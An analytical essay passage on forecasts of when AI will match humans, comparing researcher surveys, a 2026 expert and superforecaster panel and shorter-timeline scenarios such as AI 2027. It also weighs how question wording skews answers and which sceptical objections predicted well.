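The 69-year gap between the two targets in Grace's 2023 survey was even wider in the earlier surveys. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people should not come later than machines that can do every task. But researchers have always put them much later:

| Survey of AI researchers | Median date for every task | Median date for every occupation |
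|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Forecasts also depend on whether the question asks for a date or a probability, even when the definition stays the same. In 2016, researchers asked when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave a median answer of 40 years. Others, asked for the probability that this would happen within 40 years, gave a median of 30%. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such changes in wording shift forecasts by ten to fifteen years, so the same people could forecast 2047 under one wording and 2060 under another.

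*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from the most recent large panel, which answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

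The "if" is easy to lose in a headline. An 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, multiplied by a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if so, gives a 40% chance by 2050. The experts also gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 on the same condition, which makes 20% overall. (These figures combine separate medians, so they are only approximate.)

In 2025, organisers asked the same panel what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the organisers reported as the chance of rapid progress. But the share of panellists who would choose "rapid progress" is different from the chance of it happening. Someone who was certain that 23% of panellists would choose it would be nearly certain that most would not.

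Some specialists expect AGI much sooner. The team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, had moved its dates later, and by August 2026 its most optimistic member gave an even chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) returned to a forecast of 2027 for this milestone, defined as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows its development.

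Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Three months earlier, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even their fastest model. The surprise is a reason to expect progress sooner, but it also shows that the model was wrong, and they say they don't yet know why.

The gap between 2027 and 2050 is partly due to different definitions, and the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results. The panel's short-range forecasts have also underestimated progress. It expected the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but a model had already reached three hours before the survey closed. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found no clear relation between accuracy on short-range questions and views about long-run risks, so a good short-range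 record may not show whose long-run views to trust.

### Which objections predicted well

Objections about deployment have the best record. People who doubted that AI would soon replace radiologists, fill the roads with driverless taxis or transform the economy were right, often for a decade. But they underestimated how much people would pay for AI and how fast AI companies would adopt it.

Objections that named a specific obstacle have a mixed record. Objections about the physical world mostly held up, since robots were slower to arrive than researchers expected and unusual road conditions still stop driverless cars. The objection that language models could not produce original mathematics proved wrong within about a year.

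The argument that AI won't do something for years because it can't do it now looks very weak when judged by MATH, ARC-AGI-2 and the Remote Labor Index, which people remember because the scores rose so fast. Grace's 32 tasks from 2016 are a fairer sample because she chose them before anybody knew the results. A person who said in 2016 that AI would do none of them by February 2023 would have been right about 22 of the 32, or 69%. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that predicted no change did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster across all 38 settled questions, most of which were not about AI.

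The rule's weakness is that it gives the same forecast for every task. By Levermore's count, it was right about all three physical tasks on Grace's list and six of the seven that involved winning games, but wrong about writing computer code and all three kinds of question answering. A sceptic could have got most of these right by asking which tasks had plenty of written examples to learn from and which needed a body.
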